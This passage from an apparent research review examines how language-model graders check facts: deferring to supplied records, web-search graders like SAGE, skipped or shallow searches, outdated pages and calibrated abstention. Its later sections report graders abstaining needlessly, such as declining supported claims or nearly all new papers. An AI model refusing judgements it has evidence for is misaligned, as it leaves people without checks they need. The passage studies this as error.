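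Graders given only the texts wrongly flagged an updated document as replaced only when its title was nearly identical to the newer document's, and they caught fewer real replacements when the title had changed (Gemma caught 2 of 15). They may have been treating similarity as evidence of replacement. Some of the false alarms are debatable, because a few of the updates introduced a new version of a protocol that a reader might reasonably prefer.

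Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on the mix of documents. With the warning, Gemini made 21 more catches on 24 missing entries (0.875 each) and raised 6 more false alarms on 48 updated documents (0.125 each). At those rates, the warning produces more false alarms than extra catches when there are more than seven citations of updated documents for every outdated citation that the record missed. For GPT-5.5, the break-even point is 3.5. However, a missed replacement may do more harm than a false alarm.

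Other warnings have worked less well. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed graders a random low score and presented it as an earlier grade for the same work. Seven of eight models lowered their scores, by up to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 5. Telling the grader to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the overall effect, although it improved accuracy in a separate experiment on industry data with human labels. Shah and colleagues point out that their own warning named a specific, true defect in the record and that the grader could see the contrary evidence.

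A warning is less useful when the grader has nothing else to rely on. In *FutureBench*, asking Claude 3.7 to verify the passages stopped it from repeating a false answer in 247 cases, but it abstained in 243 of them and answered correctly in only four. The same request cut its accuracy with true passages from 71.6% to 56.0%, again mostly because it abstained.

Shah and colleagues also tried letting graders report that the record conflicted with the evidence, or that they couldn't confirm whether a document was current. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 missing entries, so it had detected many of the conflicts that it didn't report without this option. Gemma used the option three times, GPT-5.5 twice and Claude never.

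### Too little deference in one study, too much in the other

The graders in Lee and colleagues' study often relied too little on the supplied answer, while those in Shah and colleagues' study relied too much on the supplied record. This difference is partly due to how the studies define success. A grader that always followed the supplied material would succeed in the first study, with a gap of zero, but fail in the second, catching none of the 24 replacements.

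The four graders in Shah and colleagues' main experiment were not in the first study, so the results may differ because newer models follow supplied material more closely. That tendency could explain both why GPT-5 did very well in the first study and why its successor, GPT-5.5, missed 15 of the 24 replacements in the second. But Qwen 2.5 32B, which Shah and colleagues used in their pilot, also behaved differently in the two studies. In the first, it overrode references, and random swaps on SciQ cut its accuracy by 49.3 points. In the second, it relied on the record, and the incomplete record cut its catches on 24 missing entries from 22 to 9. The age of the models is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

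Graders also had stronger evidence against the swapped references than against the record. The swapped references contradicted school science that most models know well. To contradict the record, a grader usually had to infer from two abstracts that one document had replaced the other. Following the record is also easier, because the grader only has to accept an ordinary-looking answer, whereas following a swapped reference means marking an obviously false statement as correct.

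Graders can also follow an answer key too closely, so the difference between the two studies is probably not due to one using an answer key and the other a record. In *Beyond Case Law*, the official answers to some legal questions were brief, and the grader tended to penalise responses that gave more specific detail. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference answer improved grading on questions with a single answer but worsened it on news summaries, where many versions are acceptable. Giving the grader the news article made its criticisms more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, presumably because the grader treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

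## Graders that search the web

A grader with a search tool can look up missing facts, so nobody has to supply an answer key or a record. But it can fail at deciding when to search, finding the right pages or reading them correctly.

### From answer to verdict

A grader that searches the web usually begins by splitting a long answer into claims it can check one at a time. SAFE, an early example published by Wei and colleagues in 2024, uses a language model to split the answer into individual facts, search Google for each one and reason about the results.

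A sentence taken out of an answer often loses its meaning. For example, "It opened in 1952" can't be checked unless you know what opened. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that splits each sentence, replaces pronouns and partial names, and restores missing dates and comparisons. It then adds any other context the claim needs and checks that someone could verify the result.

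A more recent searching grader is the one that Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, designed for short answers, which don't need splitting. It goes through these steps three times:

1. The grader writes a search query. The first query uses only the question, so a wrong answer can't steer the search.
2. A search engine returns up to three results, each with a title, a short extract and a link.
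3. The grader summarises the extracts.
4. It compares the summary with the answer and notes whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. It also notes what is missing, which guides the next query.

After the third round, the grader reads its notes from all three and returns "true" or "false" with an explanation. In one case, a model said that Erica Campbell sang the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*. Graders without search accepted this answer, but SAGE found that the singer was Melonie Daniels and rejected it.

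Each verdict costs less than half a cent and takes ten model calls, three searches and about 26 seconds. A grader working from memory takes under two seconds.

### Agreement with people

Badshah and colleagues had three graduate researchers mark models' answers to questions from AmbigQA, many of which are ambiguous, and HotpotQA, which often require combining several facts. The table shows how closely GPT-4o-mini agreed with the researchers' majority verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa.

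| Answers from | AmbigQA, no search | AmbigQA, search | HotpotQA, no search | HotpotQA, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.69 |

Without search, the graders tended to accept whatever they read. With search, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4 with a reference answer did on AmbigQA (0.70–0.76), but less on HotpotQA (0.76–0.90). Searching can therefore replace a reference answer for some questions, but it seems to work less well when the grader has to combine facts from several places.

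Much of the improvement came from repeating the search. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own AmbigQA answers, a single search raised kappa from 0.38 to 0.65. Summarising and assessing the results raised it to 0.74, and three full rounds raised it to 0.91. A fourth round made the grader slightly worse, because the extra material was often redundant or irrelevant. With a different search engine, the full procedure reached only 0.70.

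These models are old, and the questions come from established benchmarks, so the answers are probably easier to find online than facts about rare entities. When Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases where SAGE disagreed with people, the most common problem (32%) was faulty reasoning from accurate evidence. In another 13%, the evidence was inconclusive, and SAGE relied on its stored knowledge and made up a justification. It has to answer "true" or "false", so it can't abstain.

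AI companies also use graders that search the web. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI gave a grader web access and had it look for errors in answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use. For GPT-5, OpenAI checked its grader by having people independently assess the claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. If so, some of the disagreements were human mistakes, and human marking is an imperfect standard for testing such graders.

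As with citations, even a low rate of false rejections can noticeably inflate the measured error rate when most claims are true. If the grader wrongly flagged 2% of true claims, those mistakes would account for nearly 2 percentage points of the 4.5% error rate OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking.

### Not searching at all

SAGE searches for every answer, but many systems let the model decide whether to search. A model that already has an answer may not check it. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested this in question-answering agents, using deaths and departures from office after the models' training cutoffs.

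The researchers asked about each event in two ways. For example, they might ask directly whether Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died in March 2026, is alive. The indirect version was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book. Hoare is an obvious suggestion, but nothing in the request prompts the agent to check whether he is alive. They kept an indirect question only if the model named the person every time it answered without search. If the model then left the person out when it could search, it had probably found the news.

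At high reasoning effort, nearly all configurations of the eight models answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. With the models' own search tools, the median drop in accuracy on the indirect questions was 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. The drop was smaller for departures from office (15.0 and 18.7 points), perhaps because models treat officeholders as likely to change. In 13 of 15 configurations that used a shared search tool, over 75% of the failures on deaths happened because the agent never checked whether the person was still alive.

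Grading is usually more like the direct question, because the claim states the fact to check. But an answer that recommends Hoare for the foreword doesn't state that he is alive. A grader that splits the answer into claims might check that Hoare has criticised early programming languages, which is true, and then pass a recommendation that can't be followed. Graders may also skip the search when an outdated claim matches their stored knowledge. Searching for every claim avoids this. Searching only when the grader is uncertain reduces the number of searches, but it doesn't help when the grader is confident and out of date.

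### Reading the extract but not the page

A grader can also search and then fail to read what it finds. For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company figures and the text of drug labels. Some of their tests closely resemble grading, because the model has to say whether a claim is accurate.

In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It replied that the claim was accurate, citing an old article on PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

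Luna opened no pages in 53.6% of the cases where it searched with its own search tool. When Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same search results, the share of cases where the model opened no pages ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3 8B. Answers based only on the extracts in the search results were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For sports facts, the open-weight models' rates were 20.2% and 2.1%, respectively.

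Models may open pages for some kinds of question and not others, so this comparison doesn't prove that reading the page prevents errors. A smaller experiment gives better evidence because the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia page directly into the prompt for about 50 outdated sports claims.

| Model | Accepted the outdated claim, had to find the page | Accepted the outdated claim, page in the prompt |
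|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Gemma did not open a page in any of its 14 failures. Qwen's remaining errors show that a model can accept the old claim even when it has the right page. To see why, the researchers estimated which football club each layer favoured, using prompts that asserted the player's old club but included his current page. When Qwen failed, some earlier layers favoured the new club, but the final layers favoured the old one. A grader checking an outdated answer is in a similar position.

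Even with these failures, search raised accuracy on the claim checks by 27 to 42 percentage points across the seven configurations. Errors may be more common in ordinary use, because most of the prompts required the model to end with a fixed verdict line. In a separate check, this requirement reduced Luna's acceptance of false claims by 17.5 points.

### Outdated and conflicting pages

Old pages stay online after the facts change, so a search can return the right page along with several that contradict it. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) developed a test for whether such pages caused a wrong answer. They first check whether the model's search results contained the evidence it needed. Then they ask the question again with only the correct evidence. If the model succeeds, they add the other pages back,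 and a failure at this point means those pages misled it.

GPT-5.4 correctly answered 70.1% of a set of difficult questions about changing facts with search and 48.6% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64.6% correctly with search. Both models failed mainly because of misleading pages, and missing evidence was a smaller problem.

A grader that chooses the newest page can still get the wrong answer. Suppose the question is who has won the most Album of the Year awards. An old page may name two people whose record has since been broken. A page from 2026 may name Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists but not overall. An unreliable website may republish the old record with a new date or make up a record.

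The models in this study were answering questions, but a grader that searches the web has to sort through the same kind of results. Answer keys also go out of date, so the grader may be correct when its verdict conflicts with an old key. Hu and colleagues found that 86% of the annotation errors in their data came from changing facts, usually because the correct answer had changed since someone recorded it.

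### Is the search or the judgement at fault?

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces evidence through every stage of a fact-checking system, using 193 claims based on Wikipedia and 100 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark. The system searches a text collection and passes at most eight passages to a grader, which in the main experiment was a Qwen 3.5 model with 9 billion parameters. A set of rules then checks whether the passages support the grader's verdict and changes it to "not enough information" if they don't.

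In the easy version, the system searched small collections that contained only evidence human annotators had selected. A single search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. In the hard version, the system searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for the AVeriTeC claims, tens of thousands of archived web documents. The table shows what went wrong on those 228 claims when the system searched once.

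| Where the error arose | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Search missed the evidence | 0 | 28 |
| Search found the evidence but the system didn't pass it on | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Grader had the complete evidence, but the final verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

The last row is less certain for the full collections. For AVeriTeC claims, it means the grader received at least one passage from every page the annotators cited, but that passage may not have been the relevant one. A missing page also doesn't prove that search caused the error, because other pages may contain the same information.

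Many of the errors in the easy version were needless abstentions. In 33 cases, the final verdict was "not enough information" even though the claim had a clear answer and complete evidence. The grader itself abstained in 15 of these, and the rules overturned its verdict in the other 18. For instance, the grader correctly reasoned that Labor Day is not "incapable of honouring workers' contributions", but it entered "supported" as its verdict on the claim that it is. Because no passage supported that verdict, the rules changed it to "not enough information". In another case, the word "states" in "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered a rule meant for claims about what someone said.

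The full Wikipedia collection produced the opposite error. Annotators had labelled 65 of the Wikipedia claims "not enough information", and the number on which the system correctly abstained fell from 49 to 14. The small collections contained nothing about the subject of most of these claims, so abstaining was easy. Once the system could find related pages, the grader usually gave a verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the evidence justified any of these verdicts, but the result suggests a page about the right subject can make a grader too confident even when the page doesn't settle the claim.

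Overall accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on the first set of Wikipedia claims, from 74% to 57% on the second, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. More searching didn't recover the loss. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, an agent that chose its own searches was 54.2% accurate, compared with 55.7% for a single search, even though the agent used about nine times as many model calls. The difference in accuracy could be chance. SAGE probably gained more from repeated searches because each search returned only three short extracts, whereas this system considered up to 40 passages each time.

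A larger grader may not help either. Ten models judged identical sets of passages, and all of them abstained on some claims that had a clear answer. The share ranged from 8% to 38%, and the 9-billion-parameter model abstained least. (The researchers didn't check whether the evidence in these sets was complete, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.)

This study and Hu and colleagues' study found different stages to be weakest. Pavlíček's system returned all the cited pages for only 6 of the 99 real-world claims, so search was a serious problem. The frontier models in Hu's study more often found what they needed and then went wrong. A team would have to trace the evidence in the same way before deciding what to fix in its own grader.

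### Rare entities and missing evidence

The web may contain almost nothing about a rare entity, so a grader that finds no mention of a claim may wrongly conclude that the claim is false. Citation checkers made the same mistake when they flagged genuine papers that they couldn't find in a database.

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, many on subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. For a sample of the articles, a GPT-4.1 nano grader extracted up to ten claims from each and compared them with Wikipedia or with up to three pages from more reliable websites. It could mark each claim as supported, refuted or "insufficient", meaning that the evidence doesn't settle it.

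The grader's instructions allow it to mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contradicts it. For example, a source that gives a school's opening year as 1850 refutes the claim that the school opened in 1920. If the source mentions only that the school is in Paris, the claim stays undecided. Saeed and Razniewski explain that without this rule, a grader treats missing information as contradiction and overcounts false claims. A separate program searches the grader's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes those rejections to "insufficient". It changed 2.3% of rejections, so the grader sometimes broke the rule.

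The table shows the results for articles by GPT-5 mini.

| Subjects and evidence | Supported | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects in Wikipedia, checked against Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random subjects, checked against other websites | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Subjects not in Wikipedia, checked against other websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The last row leaves out 122 of the 433 subjects because the search found no usable page about them. The undecided share also grew with the articles' distance from the starting subject, from 4% at one link to 43% at six, while the refuted share never exceeded 2%.

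Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects and that the evidence is simply missing, but their results don't establish this. If a model invents a detail about an obscure person, probably no page contradicts it, so most inventions would also be undecided. For subjects not in Wikipedia, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 57.6% to 99.4%, even if every verdict was correct. A more thorough search could probably have settled some of the undecided claims, because the system searched only for the subject's name, not the specific claim.

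A human annotator reviewed a small sample of the grader's verdicts and agreed with at least 90% of the "insufficient" ones. The annotator agreed less often when the grader judged a claim refuted, with 82% of 33 verdicts based on Wikipedia and 70% of 10 based on other websites. Saeed and Razniewski say the disagreements were mostly about whether the evidence contradicted the claim or just failed to mention it, so the rule reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

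People who check claims carefully also leave many undecided. Niwa and colleagues had annotators check 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All but two of the claims had at least one page to check, but the annotators still labelled 29.2% of the claims "not enough information".

Finding nothing can still be evidence against a claim, depending on how much a grader would expect to find if the claim were true. Let *t* be the probability that a search finds nothing if the claim is true, and *u* the probability that it finds nothing if the claim is false. An unsuccessful search multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *t*/*u*. Suppose the grader starts out 80% sure of a claim about a famous politician, with *t* = 0.05 and *u* = 0.90. After finding nothing, it should be only about 18% sure. For an obscure scholar, *t* might be 0.80 and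 *u* 0.98, so the probability would fall only from 80% to 77%. The strict rule therefore suits rare entities but ignores useful evidence about famous ones.

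## Whether graders say that they cannot verify a claim

When neither memory nor a search settles a claim, a grader should report that it can't verify the claim. Whether it does depends on whether its options include an answer such as "not enough information", and on whether it chooses that answer for the right claims. Even if a grader never abstains by itself, developers may be able to measure how sure it is and discard its least certain verdicts.

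### Offering the option

Some graders, such as SAGE, have no way to abstain. Others can abstain but are designed so that they almost never do. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested a small model that compares a claim with each retrieved sentence and divides its probability among "supports", "contradicts" and "neutral". The correct label for 1,025 claims was "not enough evidence", but the system labeled 978 of them supported or contradicted. In 61.5% of those cases, the model put over 90% of the probability on "neutral". The rule for the final verdict ignored this and compared only "supports" with "contradicts", so the small remaining probability decided the outcome.

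### Choosing it when evidence is lacking

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Haoran Xu tested how graders use the option to say that they cannot verify a claim. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators collected evidence for each claim and labelled the claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or having conflicting evidence. Xu gave graders the annotators' evidence and the same four options, so a failed search couldn't cause a mistake.

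The sample included 35 claims labelled as lacking evidence. A panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini judged them by majority vote. It returned "not enough information" on 24 claims (69%) and "conflicting" on five. It called each of the other six (17%) either supported or refuted.

Xu then tested four newer graders individually. The table also shows how often they gave a direction on 150 claims with conflicting evidence, and how often they were right on 100 claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted.

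| Grader | Gave a direction, evidence lacking | Gave a direction, evidence conflicting | Evidence conflicting, shorter prompt | Correct on clear claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.6% | 29.3% | 63.3% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 64.4% | 87% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 59.3% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 48.0% | 63.1% | 79% |

The first column covers only 35 claims, so the ranking is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Terra's 8.6% represents three claims and has a 95% interval of 3% to 22%, while the interval for gpt-oss-120b is 16% to 45%. The four graders gave a direction between 38% and 48% of the time on 50 claims that lacked evidence in another dataset, which was built from Wikipedia edits.

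The prompt made a large difference. The usual prompt described "conflicting" at length, with three worked examples. When Xu cut the description of each label to a short phrase, all four graders gave a direction on about 60% of the conflicting claims. Offering a label therefore achieves much less than explaining when to use it. Xu concludes that all the rates under the usual prompt are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow for claims that lack evidence, because the usual prompt described "not enough information" in only one line. A fuller description might have lowered the rates in the first column too.

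Xu also asked each grader, in a separate conversation, whether the evidence contained both support and refutation. For claims that lacked evidence, the graders said yes only 6% to 14% of the time. Xu infers that they can tell missing evidence from conflicting evidence and give a direction anyway. But a grader that mistook weak evidence for a clear case would also say no, so this doesn't show that the graders noticed anything was missing. The result for conflicting claims is more telling, because GPT-5.6 Terra could quote evidence on both sides, when asked, for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a direction.

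Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. When two people relabelled 20 of the claims, they agreed on only ten, and they never both marked the same claim as conflicting. A separate reading found that nine of the 20 had no definite truth value, usually because they lacked a date or used an undefined word such as "unfair".

Models that answer questions have also had trouble abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions, many of which had no proper answer. Larger Llama models abstained no more reliably than smaller ones, and two models trained to reason did 24% worse on average than versions without that training. One set included questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. Models that answered more of the set's other questions correctly were worse at abstaining on these. The models date from 2025 or earlier,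 and a good prompt helped them abstain.

### Withholding the evidence

A more direct test is to remove the relevant evidence and see whether the grader still reaches a verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) did this with 300 AVeriTeC claims and two Qwen 3.5 models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each claim came with at least eight passages, all written for other claims on similar topics. The prompt told the grader to use only the passages, not to fill gaps from memory, and to answer "not enough information" if evidence was missing.

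In the table, a claim counts as decided if the grader called it supported, refuted or conflicting. For comparison, the table also shows the results when the grader had the annotators' evidence.

| Grader | Decided, with evidence | Decided, evidence withheld | Matched the reference label, evidence withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 of 300 | 43 of 300 | 27 of 43 (63%) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 of 300 | 21 of 300 | 17 of 21 (81%) |

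Both graders usually abstained, as they should have. When they decided, their verdicts matched the label more often than random guesses would. Of the 300 claims, 105 are supported and 105 are refuted, so guessing "supported" or "refuted" at random would match the label about 35% of the time.

Stored knowledge could explain this. The claims come from published fact-checks, which may be in the models' training data, and a model told not to use its memory may still use it. But some of the passages may have been relevant by accident, because the researchers chose ones that shared words with the claim. The graders could also have relied on general plausibility, since some false claims sound false. They mostly repeated the verdicts they had given with the proper evidence (33 of 43 and 17 of 21), which fits any of these explanations. Running the same test on events after the graders' training cutoffs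 would rule out memory of the fact-checks.

Requiring quotations didn't solve the problem. In another procedure, two models proposed quotations for or against the claim, a third judged what each quotation established, and a program derived the verdict. With the 9-billion-parameter model in every role, this procedure still decided 38 claims. It marked the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals as refuted, based on an unrelated passage about a prank website called React 365. Both graders working alone abstained on this claim.

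### Does a correct guess count as an error?

A verdict can be right without having any support. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a model had a small table with one field marked as not supplied, instructions that missing meant unknown and not false, and permission to look the value up. It answered without looking it up. The answer would be right for one possible value of the field and wrong for another, so it could be right only by luck.

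When the search results don't include the article that matches the claim, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) counts any verdict except "not enough information" as an error, even a correct one. The paper acknowledges that there is no objective truth about when a model should abstain, but its rule rewards predictable behaviour, which developers may want.

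This standard makes sense when the grader is checking a claim against supplied documents, such as whether a summary matches its source, because knowledge from elsewhere is irrelevant. It makes less sense for reference-free grading, where the grader often has only its stored knowledge and would be penalised for correctly remembering, for example, the capital of France.

A grader's verdict looks the same whether it remembered the fact or guessed. If the 9-billion-parameter grader's verdicts without evidence are right 63% of the time, then under the cost rule for abstaining, it should abstain whenever an abstention is less than 37% as bad as an error. For the larger grader, the threshold is 19%. It might be reasonable to accept these verdicts on well-known claims, but doing so is riskier for rare entities and recent events, about which the grader remembers less.

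### Making a grader abstain

Developers can make a grader abstain even if it only answers "true" or "false". *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a method that does this with a measure of uncertainty and searches the web only when the grader is unsure.

The measure uses the probabilities that the model gives to the words "True" and "False" when it writes its verdict. If *p* is the probability of "True", the uncertainty is

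*U* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

This is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one word and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two are equally likely. At 90% for either word, it is 0.33. The system compares *U* with two thresholds, *t*₁ and *t*₂:

1. The grader judges the answer from memory. If *U* is no higher than *t*₁, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and has the grader judge again. If the new *U* is no higher than *t*₂, it accepts the second verdict.
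3. Otherwise, the system abstains and flags the answer for a person to check.

Badshah and colleagues set the thresholds using a calibration set of answers already known to be right or wrong. They run the grader on each answer with and without search, then try every pair of thresholds. For each pair, they count how many verdicts the system would accept and how many of those would be wrong. They keep the pair that accepts the most verdicts while a cautious estimate of the error rate stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

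### The error limit, worked by hand

The estimate has to be cautious because a small sample can look good by luck. If the system accepts ten verdicts and all are right, the true error rate could still be 20%. Badshah and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. For *w* errors among *m* accepted verdicts, the 95% limit is the error rate *r* at which the chance of seeing *w* or fewer errors is exactly 5%:

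Σ C(*m*, *i*) *r*ⁱ (1 − *r*)ᵐ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *w*.

C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *m* verdicts are wrong. With no errors, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − *r*)ᵐ = 0.05. The limit is then

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*).

For 59 accepted verdicts without an error, 0.05^(1/59) is about 0.9505, so the upper limit on the error rate is 4.95%. For 58 it is 5.03%. A developer who wants the limit below 5% therefore needs at least 59 accepted verdicts in the calibration set, all correct. With one error, the minimum rises to 93.

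The calculation assumes that accepted verdicts are independent and equally likely to be wrong. Badshah and colleagues prove that this assumption still holds when some verdicts come from memory and others from a search. Once the thresholds are fixed, the system accepts or rejects each verdict based only on the question and answer being graded.

### How many verdicts survive

The researchers tested four small graders on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using answers from two models. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The average error rate stayed at or below the chosen limit in all 32 combinations of grader, answering model and dataset.

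The table shows coverage (here, the share of answers with an accepted verdict) at an error limit of 20% for PopQA and for TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions.

| Grader | PopQA, Qwen3 8B's answers, memory only | With search | PopQA, Llama 3.1 70B's answers, memory only | With search | TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 70B's answers, memory only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4% | 100% | 5% | 35% | 67% | 98% |
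| Qwen3 8B | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% | 82% | 99% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15% | 100% | 15% | 77% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 100% | 12% | 77% | 48% | 86% |

When the graders worked from memory, the system could accept few of their verdicts on PopQA but many on TriviaQA. This is sensible because their verdicts were less accurate on PopQA (44–68% for Qwen3 8B's answers, where guessing would give about 50%). Search raised accuracy on those answers to 84–88% and let the system accept far more verdicts.

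After searching, the graders were wrong only 12–16% of the time, so the system could reach 100% coverage under the 20% limit by accepting every verdict. The 100% figures therefore don't show that it was good at deciding when to abstain. A 5% limit requires it to pick out the reliable verdicts, and it mostly couldn't. Coverage on the same PopQA answers fell to 19% for Qwen3 14B and at most 2% for the others. For Qwen3 8B, it dropped from 87% at a 10% limit to zero at 5%. Even the verdicts with the lowest uncertainty must have contained too many errors to meet the 5% limit.

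The researchers trained an add-on to predict from the grader's internal activity whether its verdict was correct. When they used its predictions instead of *U* to measure uncertainty, Qwen3 8B's coverage at the 5% limit rose from zero to 71%. The grader's internal activity therefore contained information about its reliability that the probabilities of "True" and "False" didn't capture. The add-on learned from PopQA questions, though, so it might do worse on unfamiliar kinds of claim.

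### What the guarantee leaves out

The mathematical guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the system uses the calibration data to pick the best of many pairs. If it tries enough pairs, some will look safe by luck. A calibration set of 1,000 answers can produce up to a million pairs. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance that the guarantee fails by the number of pairs. For a million pairs, this raises the minimum number of error-free verdicts needed for a 5% error limit from 59 to 328.

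With this correction, Qwen3 8B's coverage on PopQA at a 10% error limit falls from 87% to zero. Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts and the measured error rates stayed within the limits without it. They are probably right, but without the correction, the 87% is an experimental result with no formal guarantee. A developer could avoid the problem by choosing the thresholds on one set of labelled answers and calculating the limit on another.

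The guarantee assumes that new claims resemble the calibration set, and it covers only the average over all accepted verdicts. Suppose 90% of accepted verdicts in the calibration set concern well-known subjects, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% concern obscure ones, with an error rate of 32%. The overall error rate is 5%, so the system appears to meet a 5% target. If obscure subjects later make up 40% of accepted verdicts, the overall error rate rises to 14%, although the grader hasn't changed.

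Post-cutoff claims can cause this kind of shift because they can involve events that no earlier calibration set contains. When the researchers repeated their searches about three months later, the error rates stayed within the limits, even though many of the search results had changed. But they used the same questions from established datasets, so this tested the effect of changes in the web, not of new facts. They say that a change in the task, the grader or the model being graded requires a new calibration. For recent news, people would have to regularly check a new batch of claims, even though the grader was supposed to save them that work.

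The thresholds also can't catch an error when the grader is confident. One grader accepted the answer that Steve Carell voiced a surfer in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and called it "a well-documented fact". The actor was Johnny Depp, and a search corrected the verdict. But if the grader's uncertainty had been below the first threshold, the system would have accepted the answer without searching. Calibration can limit how often this happens on similar claims, but it can't identify which particular verdicts are wrong.

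Confidence is even harder to measure when a grader reasons before it answers. Xu examined 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, which had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. The probability of the word it chose was never below 0.99998, because it had already reached its verdict in the explanation. Badshah and colleagues had their graders write the verdict first, so *U* could still vary. Asking a grader to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem. Xu's three-model panel reported an average confidence of 0.90 when it wrongly gave a direction on conflicting evidence, compared with 0.93 when it correctly judged clear claims. Requiring a stated confidence of at least 0.90 would have let through 16 of the 28 wrong verdicts and cut accuracy on the clear claims from 78% to 65%.

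### Abstaining too often

A grader that abstains on every unfamiliar claim avoids errors on them, but it doesn't help with the claims that people are least able to check themselves. For example, when citation checkers were reminded about their training cutoff, GPT-5.1 stopped rejecting genuine new papers mainly by declining to judge nearly all of them.

The larger Qwen grader in the withheld-evidence study had a milder version of this problem. It decided fewer claims than the smaller one when the evidence was missing, but it also abstained too often when it had the annotators' evidence. It then answered "not enough information" on 151 of the 300 claims, including 59 of the 105 supported ones. One supported claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men, so the larger grader abstained, while the smaller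 one accepted the claim. Overall, the smaller grader was right on 186 claims and the larger one on 156.

Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the two models differ mainly in how readily they decide. A signal detection analysis supports this conclusion. Sensitivity here is the gap between a grader's decision rates with and without the evidence, after converting both to standard normal scores. It is about 1.5 for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. The larger model was more cautious, but no better at recognising when it had enough evidence. The researchers had developed the prompt with the smaller model and turned off reasoning, so other settings might suit the larger one better.

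Graders sometimes abstain needlessly because they require too explicit a statement. Pavlíček and colleagues traced errors through a fact-checking system and found graders that required a passage stating outright that the claim was false, while the annotators accepted a film's description as science fiction as evidence that it was not a horror film. A grader this literal will often abstain on rare entities, because a source may never address the exact claim.

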